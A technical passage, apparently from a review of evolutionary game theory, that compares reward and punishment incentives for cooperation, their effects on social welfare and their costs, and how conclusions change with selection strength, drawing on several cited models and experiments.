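- Pool punishers alone make up only a seventh if they fine just defectors, but the whole population if they fine ordinary cooperators too.
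- If both kinds compete, peer punishers reach about 95 per cent without fines for ordinary cooperators, and pool punishers take over completely with them.

If the game is compulsory, only defectors remain. In the simulations, the fine and its cost to a peer punisher are both 0.7, so the net incentive s − ε is zero. Under weak selection, this peer punishment would not reduce the long-run share of defectors. With infinitely strong selection, only the sign of a payoff difference matters, which is how such inefficient punishment can dominate the optional game. Sigmund and colleagues note that when selection is weak, all strategies are about equally frequent.

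### Why punishment does better in simulations

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, compare peer punishment and peer reward. Fifty players play the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 under the Fermi rule, with ε = 1, a mutation rate of 0.01 and β between 0.001 and 1. Each population contains ordinary cooperators, defectors and either punishers or rewarders. For values of s up to 5, punishment produces more cooperation than reward in most cases, although reward usually leaves the players better off. The first-order rule for large populations and rare mutation predicts equal cooperation under the two schemes.

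At β = 0.001, the results are close to a tie. Han and colleagues report total cooperation near two thirds even when s is zero, and the first-order calculation gives 66 to 67 per cent over the whole range of s. Punishment should still have a small lead, for two reasons. The population is finite, so the rewarders' inability to reward themselves has some effect. Mutation is also too frequent for the rare-mutation rule. Mutants in this model always switch to a different strategy, which is equivalent to choosing at random among all three with u = 0.015, and the Fermi rule doubles the effect of mutation. Nu is therefore effectively about 1.5, and all three types are often present together. At s = 5, the two effects give punishment a lead of about 0.05 percentage points, too small to see on a graph.

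Punishment leads to visibly more cooperation than reward only when selection is stronger. For β = 0.1, s = 5 and rare mutation, the exact fixation probabilities give a long-run cooperation level of about 39 per cent with punishers and 28 per cent with rewarders. Without ordinary cooperators, the level would be about 99 per cent under either scheme. Rewarders are still better at invading defectors, with an Nρ of 0.99 compared with 0.45 for punishers. But an ordinary cooperator has an Nρ of 5.2 in a population of rewarders and only 1 in a population of punishers. To first order, total cooperation does not change when ordinary cooperators replace rewarders, since both cooperate. At β = 0.1 this replacement lowers total cooperation, because defectors then quickly replace the ordinary cooperators.

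At β = 1, Han and colleagues find very little cooperation under either scheme for s up to 5, but higher values of s can produce high levels.

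## Which scheme leaves the population better off?

A scheme can raise cooperation and still leave the population worse off, because the rewards or punishments may cost more than the extra cooperation produces. Social welfare accounts for both, since it is the total payoff of all players minus what the institution spends.

In the donation game, i cooperators add i(b − c) to the total payoff. Suppose that an institution spends θ on every cooperator and that each reward raises its target's payoff by aθ, where a is the efficiency of reward. Welfare is then

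i[(b − c) + (a − 1)θ].

If the institution instead spends θ on punishing every defector, each of the N − i defectors loses âθ, where â is the efficiency of punishment. Welfare is then

i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + â)θ.

Nguyen and colleagues base their 2026 analysis on these two functions. They also cover the public goods game, where (r − 1)c replaces b − c. Below, v denotes this net value of one cooperator in either game. It is 1 in the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and 2 in the public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1.

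A reward moves money from the institution to a player, so it reduces welfare only by the part lost on the way, (1 − a)θ. A punishment reduces welfare by both what the institution spends and what the defector loses. Changing a target's payoff by one unit therefore reduces welfare by 1/a − 1 through reward and by 1/â + 1 through punishment.

### The limit of weak selection

When selection strength goes to zero, incentives no longer affect behaviour, and half the players cooperate on average. Welfare per player is then

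[v + (a − 1)θ]/2 under reward and [v − (1 + â)θ]/2 under punishment.

Both are linear in θ. Reward leaves welfare unchanged at a = 1, raises it when a > 1 and lowers it when a < 1. Punishment always lowers welfare, however efficient it is. Nguyen and colleagues obtain the same result with N²H in place of the factor one half, because they add up welfare over the same steps as the expected-cost function.

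### What the extra cooperation is worth

At small but positive β, incentives do change behaviour. The long-run average number of cooperators is Np, so average welfare per step, with uniform states included, is

Np[v + (a − 1)θ] under reward and N[pv − (1 − p)(1 + â)θ] under punishment.

These expressions are exact. Under rare mutation, raising the payoff gap by one unit raises p by about β(N − 1)/4. The additional cooperation is therefore worth

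N(N − 1)βv/4

per unit of payoff change. For 50 players, v = 1 and β = 0.001, this is 0.61 per step for the whole population, which would earn 50 if everyone cooperated. More frequent mutation reduces the gain. Under the Fermi rule it falls by about half at u = 0.01.

A reward with efficiency a = 1 costs society nothing, so society gains the full amount. A small reward that wastes some money still raises welfare if β(N − 1)v exceeds about 2(1 − a)/a. In this example, a must be above roughly 0.976, so the institution can lose up to about 2.4 per cent of its money in delivering the reward.

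A small punishment raises welfare only if

β(N − 1)v > 2(1 + â)/â.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.049. The right-hand side is 4 when â = 1 and stays above 2 however efficient punishment becomes. Under weak selection, β × N × |δ| is far below one, so the condition can hold only if v is many times larger than the payoff gap. For instance, with b = 100 and c = 1, v is 99 and the gap is about −3. With these values and β = 0.001, a punishment of 1 raises welfare per player from 45.8 to 46.0.

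The next table gives welfare per player in the usual donation game, with N = 50, b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.001 and rare mutation.

| Spending per target θ | Reward, a = 1.2 | Reward, a = 1 | Reward, a = 0.8 | Punishment, â = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 | −3.97 |
| 20 | 3.77 | 0.72 | −2.03 | −10.6 |

At an efficiency of 0.8, a reward of 5 raises cooperation from 49 to 54 per cent but eliminates all the welfare that cooperation creates.

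Extreme punishments are an exception. At θ = 200 almost no defectors remain, so the institution hardly ever punishes anyone, and welfare per player is about 0.98. But selection is then far from weak, and the result holds only if mutation is so rare that new defectors almost never appear.

The mixed scheme, which targets only the smaller group, avoids most of the loss. It costs very little under rare mutation, so welfare is close to Npv even if both instruments are wasteful. Nguyen and colleagues leave such schemes to future work.

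### Optimal incentives away from the limit

For rewards with a = 1, Nguyen and colleagues prove that, at any selection strength, welfare rises with θ up to a single optimum and then falls. For 50 players, they find numerically that the optimum is where β(θ + δ) is about 0.057. In the donation game, the optimal reward is therefore about 58 at β = 0.001, 1.6 at β = 0.1 and 1.1 at β = 1. The long-run level of cooperation at the optimum is about 94 per cent in each case.

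A costless transfer can be too large because Nguyen and colleagues count only mixed states. A larger reward helps cooperators take over sooner, and the count stops when they do. The sum peaks at less than one per cent above its value under neutral drift, and very strong selection in favour of cooperators brings it about 39 per cent below that value. If uniform states count, welfare under an even transfer is Npv, which rises with θ and levels off as p approaches one.

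When a differs from 1, their welfare curve can have several turning points:

- If a is above 1, welfare eventually grows without limit. Above a critical selection strength it first rises, then falls, and then rises again.
- If a is below 1 but above a threshold a*, welfare falls steadily once θ is past the point where cooperators gain a clear advantage. Any useful optimum lies before that point.
- If a is below a*, welfare past that point falls steadily under weaker selection. Under stronger selection it falls, recovers for a while and falls again.

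In the donation game, a* is [c(N − 1) + b]/(Nb), or 0.51 in the running example. At this efficiency, a reward just large enough to offset the defectors' advantage wastes exactly the value v that each cooperator creates. Below a*, welfare is already negative when cooperators gain the advantage, so the later local peak is only a smaller loss. The derivative in the proof shows that welfare does not increase in the weaker-selection case, although the theorem as printed states that it does not decrease.

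These multiple optima also come from the choice of what to count. With uniform states included and rare mutation, the relative change in welfare per unit of θ is

aβ(N − 1)(1 − p) − (1 − a)/(v − (1 − a)θ).

When a < 1, the first term shrinks as θ grows, and the second grows as long as welfare is positive, so welfare has at most one peak. When a > 1, welfare always rises with θ.

Another of their theorems shows that the best reward is either zero or close to −δ/a, the amount that makes cooperators and defectors earn the same, with an error of order 1/(aβ). For punishment, the corresponding amount is −δ/â and the error is of order (log β)/(âβ). Both results are informative when selection is strong, but at β = 0.001 the permitted error is so large that an optimum of 58 is consistent with an equalizing amount of 1.04. In their example with 100 players, b = 2, c = 1 and a = 0.8, the best reward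 is zero under weak selection and jumps to a positive value once β passes a threshold. To find a positive optimum for punishment, they had to use b = 5 and c = 0.2, a benefit 25 times the cost. With less extreme payoffs, the best punishment was often zero.

The reward that maximises welfare generally differs from the cheapest reward that reaches a required level of cooperation. For 50 players, a = 1 and β = 0.1, welfare by Nguyen and colleagues' measure is highest at a reward of about 1.6. The cheapest sufficient reward is below this optimum for a target of 70 per cent cooperation, at 1.21, and above it for a target of 99 per cent, at 1.98.

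### When does reward beat punishment?

Nguyen and colleagues also ask when reward gives at least as much welfare as punishment at every incentive size. Their theorem matches the schemes by the size of their effect on the target's payoff, although they describe the result as a comparison for any given budget. They compare a punishment of θ with a reward of âθ/a, so spending per target differs unless a and â are equal.

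In the weak-selection limit, the comparison depends only on the social cost per unit of payoff change, and reward is better if

1/a < 1/â + 2.

The 2 arises because replacing a punishment with a reward turns a player's loss of one unit into a gain of one unit. Rewards are therefore always better than equally efficient punishment, and rewards that deliver at least half of what is spent on them are better than even perfectly efficient punishment.

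The requirement is slightly stricter away from the limit. For 50 players, rewards that are as efficient as punishment are better at every incentive size if a is at least 0.098, and rewards with a above about 0.55 are better however efficient punishment is. In a numerical example with 100 players, b = 5, c = 0.2 and a = 0.3, reward was better at every incentive size when â was 0.45, but punishment was better at intermediate sizes when â was 0.6.

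Counting uniform states weakens this result considerably, because rewards continue when everyone cooperates and punishments don't. For equal effects on payoffs, punishment then gives more welfare if

p/(1 − p) > (1/â + 1)/(1/a − 1).

This happens once cooperation exceeds 90 per cent if both efficiencies are 0.8, or 75 per cent if both are 0.5. Only rewards delivered without any loss of money are certain to be at least as good at every level of cooperation.

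### Welfare in simulations

Han and colleagues calculated welfare from the full stationary distribution, so their results include uniform states. For institutional incentives they used 50 players, b = 2, c = 1, β = 0.1 and a 0.001 probability of mutating to the other strategy. They set the change in the target's payoff and varied its cost. Reward produced positive welfare over a much wider range than punishment. As the reward increased, welfare levelled off with a = 1 and kept rising with a above 1. With a = 0.7, the best reward raised a cooperator's payoff by about 1.2. The rare-mutation formula gives a similar optimum of about 1.3, where welfare is only four per cent higher than at 1.2.

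Their results for punishment are harder to explain. They report that positive welfare requires an efficiency above 2, and that at an efficiency of 3 the best punishment lowers a defector's payoff by about 1.6. But if players average their payoffs over all partners, the stated parameters imply that a punishment of 3 leaves only about one per cent defectors. Welfare per player is then about 0.94 at an efficiency of 3 and still about 0.92 at an efficiency of 1. With a punishment of 1.6, it is at most 0.89 at an efficiency of 3. Their case against strong institutional punishment therefore looks overstated.

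The difference between peer reward and peer punishment is better supported. Han and colleagues found that reward gave higher welfare in most cases, and that more severe punishments usually lowered welfare. At their lowest selection strength, 0.001, neutral drift is enough to explain this. With three strategies and a mutation rate of 0.01, a randomly chosen player punishes a randomly chosen partner in about 7 per cent of encounters when the model includes punishers, and rewards the partner in about 27 per cent when it includes rewarders. Each punishment destroys s + ε, where s is its effect and ε its cost to the punisher, and each reward creates s − ε. With ε = 1 and s = 5, welfare per player is about 0.26 with punishers and 1.73 with rewarders, although the level of cooperation is almost the same. With the same ε, rewards do worse only if s is below about 0.6.

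In their lattice simulations with all four strategies, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that peer rewarders did more for welfare than peer punishers. Raising the cost to the enforcer from 0 to 1 reduced welfare as much as raising the effect from 2 to 3 increased it. An institution that punished peer rewarders reduced welfare about twice as much as one that punished peer punishers.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* compares cost and welfare on a square lattice of 100 × 100 players. Each player meets four neighbours and copies the one with the highest score. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns 1.8 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. Results are averages over ten runs of 50 generations each. One policy rewarded a cooperator only if few enough of its neighbours cooperated. With the threshold set at 3, a reward of about 2.6 per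 recipient brought cooperation above 90 per cent at the lowest cost, while a reward of about 3.0 gave the highest welfare. Under a policy based only on the total number of cooperators, welfare also peaked away from the lowest-cost reward if payments stopped before everyone cooperated. These simulations confirm that minimising cost and maximising welfare can conflict, but they do not test the weak-selection results, because always copying the best neighbour amounts to very strong selection.

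### Whose money counts?

The advantage of reward depends on counting payments to players as gains in welfare. The 2025 lattice paper assumes that an external budget funds the rewards, but still subtracts the spending from welfare, so the funder's money counts as much as the players'. If only players' payoffs counted, every reward would look beneficial, even if most of its budget were wasted.

The players could also fund the scheme themselves. An equal levy on everyone lowers all payoffs by the same amount, so it does not affect who copies whom. It also makes the welfare function easier to interpret, because welfare per player is then the average payoff after the levy. In a fully cooperative population, each player pays θ and gets back aθ, so at a = 1 the scheme returns everyone's money. A proportional tax, by contrast, shrinks payoff differences, which has the same effect as weaker selection.

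*The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation* (Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer, 2026) models a government that pays bonuses to cooperators out of an income tax. The government must also pay to identify cooperators and repair the damage defectors cause. In one example, each player meets four others per round, the tax rate is 40 per cent and each defector causes damage that costs 2 to repair. If everyone defects, the tax raises 1.6 per player, which is less than the repairs cost, so nothing is left for bonuses. Cooperation can therefore collapse if it falls below a tipping point, which cannot happen with an external budget.

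Identification errors weaken the incentive but, unlike a low efficiency a, do not destroy welfare directly, because the money still reaches players. If the government recognises each player's strategy correctly 80 per cent of the time, a bonus of 1 raises the payoff gap by only 0.6, because some defectors get it too. Better identification costs more, and in the model perfect accuracy is infinitely expensive. Vaccario and colleagues find that cooperation is highest at an accuracy below 100 per cent, since money spent on further accuracy is not available for bonuses.

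They leave bonuses out of the total that the government should maximise, because otherwise it could raise measured happiness just by paying larger bonuses. A similar rule for the institution here would count only payoffs from the game and subtract all spending. Punishments could also be fines that the institution keeps. The table shows how much society loses per target under each rule, for each unit of change in the target's payoff.

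| What counts | Reward | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| All payoffs, minus spending | 1/a − 1 | 1/â + 1 |
| The same, but the institution keeps the fines | 1/a − 1 | 1/â |
| Payoffs from the game only, minus spending | 1/a | 1/â |

Under the last rule, equally efficient rewards and punishments reduce welfare by the same amount per recipient, so the scheme with fewer recipients is better. Punishment therefore gives higher welfare whenever more than half the population cooperates. In the donation game with β = 0.001, a target of 70 per cent cooperation and both efficiencies at 1, welfare per player is 0.7 under reward and −10.3 under punishment if all payoffs count. If only payoffs from the game count, it is −12.1 under reward and −4.8 under punishment.

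Fines that the institution keeps are much less harmful than punishments that destroy value. A small fine raises welfare if β(N − 1)v exceeds 2/â. In the running example, the institution must therefore collect at least 41 units for each unit it spends on enforcement.

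## Do the conclusions survive stronger selection?

Some of the conclusions do not depend on weak selection. With two strategies, a constant payoff gap and rare mutation, the formula for the long-run level is exact, so cooperators are the minority at any β if the gap is negative. By the same formula, rewards and punishments of equal size are equally effective, and an incentive of −δ brings cooperation to one half. Selection strength can change the conclusions when there are more than two strategies, when the details of the copying rule matter, or when the result depends on how long the population stays mixed, as an institution's costs do.

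### Which copying rules agree

Under the Fermi rule, a learner's chance of copying follows one particular curve. Wu, Altrock and colleagues replaced it with a general function g(βx), where x is the model's payoff advantage over the learner. The function must be smooth, never fall as x rises, and be positive at zero. Fixation probabilities then agree with those of the Fermi rule up to second order in β, provided that β is first multiplied by

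κ = 2g′(0)/g(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of the function at zero. For a constant gap, the expansion is

Nρ_C ≈ 1 + κβ(N − 1)δ/2 + (κβ)²(N − 1)(N − 2)δ²/12.

The Fermi rule has κ = 1. In the donation game with N = 50, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.01, the first-order term is −0.255 and the second-order term is 0.021. Adding them to the neutral value of 1 gives 0.766, which matches the exact value to three figures.

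The factor κ measures how sensitive copying is to payoffs relative to how often it happens. If players copy an equally successful player only about five per cent of the time, but otherwise respond along the same S-shaped curve, κ is about 1.9 and selection is nearly twice as strong as under the Fermi rule with the same β. The same β in two papers can therefore correspond to different strengths of selection.

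Moran processes with different fitness maps also agree to first order, but not to second order. In the example, the second-order coefficient is 212 with exponential fitness and 217 with the linear map 1 + β × payoff, a negligible difference at β = 0.01. However, the linear map's coefficient depends on the absolute payoffs as well as the gap between them. Giving everyone 10 extra units of payoff raises it to 472 but leaves the exponential map's coefficient unchanged.

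McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, use this difference to argue for the exponential map. They assume that fitness is never negative, never falls as payoff rises, and has no jumps, that selection strength multiplies payoffs, and that giving everyone the same extra payoff has no effect on who reproduces. Only the exponential map meets all these conditions, up to a rescaling of β. The choice of map hardly matters under weak selection but can matter a great deal under stronger selection.

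Under a few rules, payoffs have no first-order effect. If the Fermi function uses the cube of βx instead of βx, its slope at zero is zero and payoffs first matter at third order. In the donation game, this makes selection extremely weak without changing its direction. In games with a varying payoff gap, the one-third law can also fail, because cubing gives large gaps much more weight than small ones. If players copy only those who earn more, the weak-selection limit does not exist, because even a tiny payoff difference determines the direction of change.

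The duration of a takeover is less universal than its probability. The first-order change in duration depends only on how steeply the gap varies with the number of cooperators, and Wu, Altrock and colleagues found no general rescaling beyond that order. In the donation game this change is zero, so a successful takeover lasts about 4,900 steps under the Fermi rule and 2,450 in the Moran process, as it would under neutral drift. Surprisingly, a lone cooperator that succeeds takes as long on average as a lone defector that succeeds, at any selection strength. In the earlier snowdrift game, β = 0.001 lengthens the average takeover by about one per cent under either rule, because selection slows the population near its stable mixture.

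### When the ranking changes

In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (2013), Wu, García and colleagues studied whether the ranking of strategies by long-run share stays the same as selection gets stronger, assuming rare mutation. For two strategies in a two-player game, the ranking does not change under any pairwise comparison rule of the general kind described above.

The reason is the symmetry behind the earlier condition of Antal, Nowak and Traulsen. The payoff gap between the strategies when i players use the first strategy and the gap when N − i players use it always add up to the same total, so a rule that responds more to larger gaps cannot change which strategy is ahead overall.

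In games with three or more players, the gap may follow a curve, which breaks the symmetry. The Fermi rule still preserves the order, because the odds of the first strategy are exp(β × the sum of the gaps), and the sign of the sum does not depend on β. Other rules may change the order, as Wu, García and colleagues show in a three-player example with an imitation function based on the error function. The graph of this imitation function looks almost the same as the Fermi function's.

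This can happen in a population of four where the first strategy's gaps in the three mixed states are 3, −2 and −2. The gaps sum to −1, so under the Fermi rule the first strategy is always the less common one. Under the error function, the logarithm of the odds grows roughly with the square of a large gap. Since 3² is more than 2² + 2², the first strategy becomes the more common one once β exceeds about 1.4.

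With three or more strategies, the order of their shares can change as selection strengthens, even in two-player games under the Fermi rule. Wu, García and colleagues drew payoffs at random and counted these changes as β increased. The order changed at least once in more than a quarter of games with three strategies, more than half of those with four, and almost all of those with eight. They also proved that checking only the two extremes of selection strength can miss a change. For any chosen β and a large enough population, there is a three-strategy game in which all shares are equal under both zero and infinitely strong selection, but the order changes at the chosen β.

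Wang and Durrett (2018), in a paper with the same title, give a simple case with three strategies. As a lone invader, strategy 1 beats strategy 2 with a payoff advantage of 1, strategy 2 beats strategy 3 with an advantage of 2, and strategy 3 beats strategy 1 with an advantage of 4. Under weak selection, strategy 3 is the most common, followed by 2 and then 1. Once β × N exceeds about 2, strategy 2 overtakes strategy 3. Under strong selection, each strategy lasts until the one that beats it arrives, and it lasts longer if that invader's advantage is smaller. The shares are therefore 4/7 for strategy 2, 2/7 for strategy 3 and 1/7 for strategy 1.

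Random payoffs are a poor guide to how often this happens in games of cooperation, whose payoffs have a definite structure. But the main example in the 2013 paper is the compulsory public goods game with punishers, ordinary cooperators and defectors described earlier. According to the exact fixation probabilities, defectors overtake punishers as the most common strategy at about β = 0.05, where each makes up about 42 per cent of the population. Wu, García and colleagues note that their results for three or more strategies also apply to the Moran process with exponential fitness. Conclusions about peer punishment are therefore much less secure under stronger selection than conclusions about a single institution facing only cooperators and defectors.

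Networks can cause similar reversals. In the Moran step on a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, weak selection never favours cooperation. McAvoy and colleagues show that intermediate selection can favour prosocial behaviour under this kind of updating. Selection must be weak enough for rare cooperators to become established by chance, and strong enough for them to spread afterwards.

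### When a larger incentive is cheaper

The smallest sufficient incentive is not always the cheapest. Duong and Han prove that the expected cost of an incentive rises steadily with θ only if selection strength is at or below a threshold β*. Above the threshold, the cost rises, falls over some range and then rises again. They prove this exact shape for populations of up to 100 and conjecture it for larger ones.

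Their measure counts only payments made while the population is mixed. When θ is close to −δ, neither strategy has much advantage, so the population may drift for a long time. A larger incentive costs more per step but helps cooperators take over sooner. Under strong selection, the time saved can outweigh the larger payments.

For rewards in a population of three, the expected cost is

E = (9θ/4) × [5 + (4eˣ − 1)/(1 + eˣ + e²ˣ)], with x = β(θ + δ).

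Setting its derivative to zero shows that the cost can fall only if β × |δ| exceeds 10.93. In the donation game with b = 1.8 and c = 1, the gap δ is −1.9, so the threshold β* is 10.93/1.9, or 5.75. (The function that Duong and Han print for this case has half the correct denominator, but their threshold is right.) For 50 players, the critical value of β × |δ| is 3.15 and the gap is −1.037, so β* is 3.04.

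If three players play this game with β = 10 and the institution wants at least 70 per cent cooperation, the smallest sufficient reward is 1.94.

| Reward θ | Long-run cooperation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.845 | 25% | 23.60 |
| 1.942 | 70% | 26.45 |
| 1.972 | 81% | 26.59 |
| 2.160 | 99.4% | 25.61 |

Raising the reward from 1.94 to 2.16 lowers the cost by about three per cent and raises cooperation from 70 to over 99 per cent. A reward of 2.16 is the cheapest choice for any cooperation target between about 49 and 99.4 per cent. The smallest sufficient reward is still cheapest for a target of 25 per cent, and also for targets above 99.4 per cent, because the cost only rises as the reward increases beyond 2.16.

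The saving is greater in larger populations. With 50 players and β = 10, raising the reward from 1.04 to 1.27 lowers the expected cost by almost a fifth, from about 11,700 to 9,450. Duong and Han find that when the population is large enough and β is far enough above the threshold, the larger optimum is cheapest for all targets between 1 and 99 per cent.

The threshold also depends on the scheme. With three players, b = 2 and c = 1, it is 5.46 for reward, 2.56 for punishment and 3.67 for the mixed scheme that targets the smaller group. The last value is from Duong and colleagues' paper on hybrid incentives, and the other two follow from the same calculation. Punishment has the lowest threshold because a larger incentive shifts the population towards states with few defectors to punish.

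All these values are far outside the weak regime. For 50 players, if β × |δ| = 3.15, then β × N × |δ| is about 157. An institution that faces weak selection can therefore choose the smallest sufficient reward without checking whether a larger one would cost less.

This rule depends on leaving out what the institution spends while the population is uniform. If those payments count, the average cost per step of rewarding everyone is Nθp, which always rises with θ, so there is no threshold. The cost of punishment is Nθ(1 − p), which rises and then falls at any positive β when mutation is rare. In the usual donation game with 50 players, b = 2, c = 1 and β = 0.001, it peaks at about 296 per step when θ is 26 and cooperation is 78 per cent. Raising θ to 46 brings cooperation to 90 per cent and lowers the cost to about 229, so severe punishment can be cheaper than moderate punishment even when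 β is very small.

### Reward and punishment under strong selection

As β grows without limit, the direction of each change becomes certain. If θ is above −δ, the number of cooperators can only rise. With j cooperators, the next change takes an average of N²/(j(N − j)) steps.

A lone cooperator's descendants then pass through every mixed state. Along the way, rewards and punishments each cost N²θH, where H is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). A lone defector disappears at the first change. Until then, an institution that rewards cooperators pays N − 1 players, while one that punishes defectors pays to punish only one. This period costs N²θ under reward and N²θ/(N − 1) under punishment, which is the only difference in cost between the two schemes. If θ is below −δ, these last two costs are swapped.

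The next table gives the limits for 50 players. In the first three rows, the mutant is equally likely to be of either kind, as Duong and Han assume. The last three rows use the long-run weights from Duong and colleagues' 2025 paper.

| Scheme and weights | θ below −δ | θ = −δ | θ above −δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, equal weights | 5,625θ | 11,198θ | 6,849θ |
| Punishment, equal weights | 6,849θ | 11,198θ | 5,625θ |
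| Smaller group, equal weights | 1,733θ | 3,416θ | 1,733θ |
| Reward, long-run weights | 51θ | 11,198θ | 2,500θ |
| Punishment, long-run weights | 2,500θ | 11,198θ | 51θ |
| Smaller group, long-run weights | 51θ | 3,416θ | 51θ |

With equal weights, reward costs 22 per cent more than punishment above −δ. With long-run weights it costs 49 times as much, because almost every mutant is then a defector in a cooperating population. Punishment is still cheaper, as it is under weak selection, but the two schemes are no longer nearly tied.

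The middle column does not depend on β, since the population drifts neutrally when θ equals −δ. In the columns on either side, stronger selection makes an incentive of a given size cheaper. In a very large population with equal weights, the cost of either pure scheme in the donation game is (1 + exp(−β|θ − c|))/2 times its value under neutral drift, so the saving never exceeds one half. With β = 1, c = 1 and θ = 2, the cost is 68 per cent of its neutral value.

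### When the gap varies

If the payoff gap depends on the number of cooperators, the long-run level still follows from the average gap. Costs change more, because the same incentive may give cooperators the advantage in some states but not in others. The strong-selection limits in the 2025 paper therefore cover only incentives small enough to leave defectors ahead in every state or large enough to put cooperators ahead in every state.

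Between these limits, costs can be very large. One of the paper's games is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator earns nothing. With ten players, cooperators' average payoff minus defectors' is −1.33 when there is one cooperator and −2.22 when there are nine. A reward of 1.78 therefore gives whichever type is rare the higher payoff, and selection holds the population near an even split.

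At β = 10 this mixture lasts about 760,000 steps, and the institution spends about 6.8 million on rewards before the population becomes uniform. If the gap were constant at its average value, the same reward would cost about 500. A reward of 3 puts cooperators ahead at every population composition and costs about 300. A moderate incentive can therefore be the worst choice under strong selection, and by a much larger margin than in the donation game. The rare-mutation assumption also becomes doubtful, since a new mutant would almost certainly appear within 760,000 steps unless mutation were extremely rare.

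Duong and colleagues report that the cost of rewards rises steadily in a Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as the snowdrift game. This can be true only while selection is fairly weak. With their payoffs, ten players and β = 5, the cost falls from about 850,000 at θ = 0.22 to about 200 at θ = 2.

In their Stag Hunt, where cooperation is the better choice if the partner also cooperates, they find that costs rise to a peak, fall sharply and then seem to level off. For punishment under strong selection, the fall makes sense because each strategy does better when it is common. Once the incentive makes cooperation the usual state, the few defectors who appear soon vanish. The levelling off must be temporary, since any scheme's cost eventually grows in proportion to θ. In the collective risk game, the rise and fall in cost become more pronounced as the risk of loss increases.

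### How strong is selection among people?

Experiments can estimate selection strength by recording whom people copy and how often they change strategy for no visible reason. Wu, Altrock and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues as a sign that human strategy updating has some features of weak selection. *Aspiration Dynamics of Multi-player Games in Finite Populations* (2014) also describes the measured selection strength as possibly low, but adds that it is unclear how far people's updating differs from random change.

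In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people who played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a square lattice. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed after every interaction in ten. According to the paper's full title, the updating behaviour they inferred does not promote cooperation in social networks.

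The 400 people were in 25 groups of 16. For the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, selection in a group of this size is weak only if β is well below 0.055. At β = 0.055, a player following the Fermi rule copies someone who earned one unit more with probability 0.514, and someone who earned one unit less with probability 0.486. An experimenter would need about 5,300 comparisons to separate these two rates by two standard errors. It is therefore hard to distinguish weak selection from no selection unless an experiment records many decisions.

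Average behaviour is even less informative, because random strategy change (mutation) also pulls cooperation towards one half. Suppose that 40 per cent of a large population cooperates and that the cost of cooperating is 1. Balancing selection against mutation in the Moran process gives β = 0.046 if the mutation rate is 0.1, but β = 0.42 if it is 0.5. The average level of cooperation mainly determines the ratio of selection strength to mutation, so measuring either one separately requires data on individual decisions.

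The same problem affects estimates from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. According to *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, responders in a simple model with selection alone evolve to accept any positive offer. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues added random mutation in 2013. According to *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, every player in their model meets every other, and reproduction is proportional to exp(w × average payoff), the same exponential map as in the Moran process here. Offers and acceptance thresholds mutate at random with a fixed probability.

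McAvoy and colleagues report that models with intermediate selection strength reproduce experimental results in the ultimatum game and in a related anticipation game. This evidence is indirect, because a model may match average offers for the wrong reasons. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* tested a different model, with intervals between births, and found that a mutation rate of 0.1 fit human behaviour less well than lower rates did. It concludes that high mutation rates in that model cannot adequately explain how people play.

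Even a reliable estimate of β would not be enough to tell whether a real population is in the weak regime, because that also depends on the population size and the mutation rate. If mutation is rare, β × N × |δ| must be small, so in a well-mixed population of a million almost any response to payoffs is too strong. If mutation is frequent, the earlier formula for any mutation rate gives a looser condition. β × |δ| then only has to be much smaller than the mutation rate, regardless of population size.

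### The case for and against weak selection

The main argument for weak selection is that a game is only one of many influences on a player's success. McAvoy and colleagues apply this argument to culture, where a new behaviour may go largely unnoticed among the many each person displays.

*Evolutionary game theory* (2009) describes another justification for weak selection, in which the game strongly affects fitness but the competing strategies are nearly identical. In the donation game, both versions lead to the same mathematics because only β times the payoff gap matters. If cooperators give one hundredth of the usual gift at one hundredth of the usual cost, selection at β = 1 is as weak as it is at β = 0.01 with the usual values.

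The other reason to assume weak selection is convenience. First-order results often reduce to a short inequality, whereas intermediate selection usually requires numerical work for each game. Most standard copying rules also agree to first order in a well-mixed population with two strategies, so the results do not depend on details of imitation that nobody has measured.

However, selection is sometimes strong in nature. McAvoy and colleagues cite the peppered moth, whose darker form spread in England after soot blackened the surfaces that had camouflaged the lighter form. Theorists also often choose strong selection. For instance, *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* uses a selection strength of 10 in a population of 50. According to *Evolutionary game theory*, weak selection largely suppresses the influence of population structure.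 Under strong selection, the same networks have much larger effects, and these effects are often opposite in the Stag Hunt and the snowdrift game.

The strongest objection to assuming weak selection for incentives is that an institution intends its payments to matter. The game may be a minor influence before the institution acts, but this is less convincing once the reward is 18 times the cost of cooperating, as the 70 per cent target requires at β = 0.001. The exact formulas still apply to such payments if there are two strategies and a constant payoff gap. With several strategies or a varying gap, a first-order result is reliable only if the gap stays small after the institution adds its incentive.
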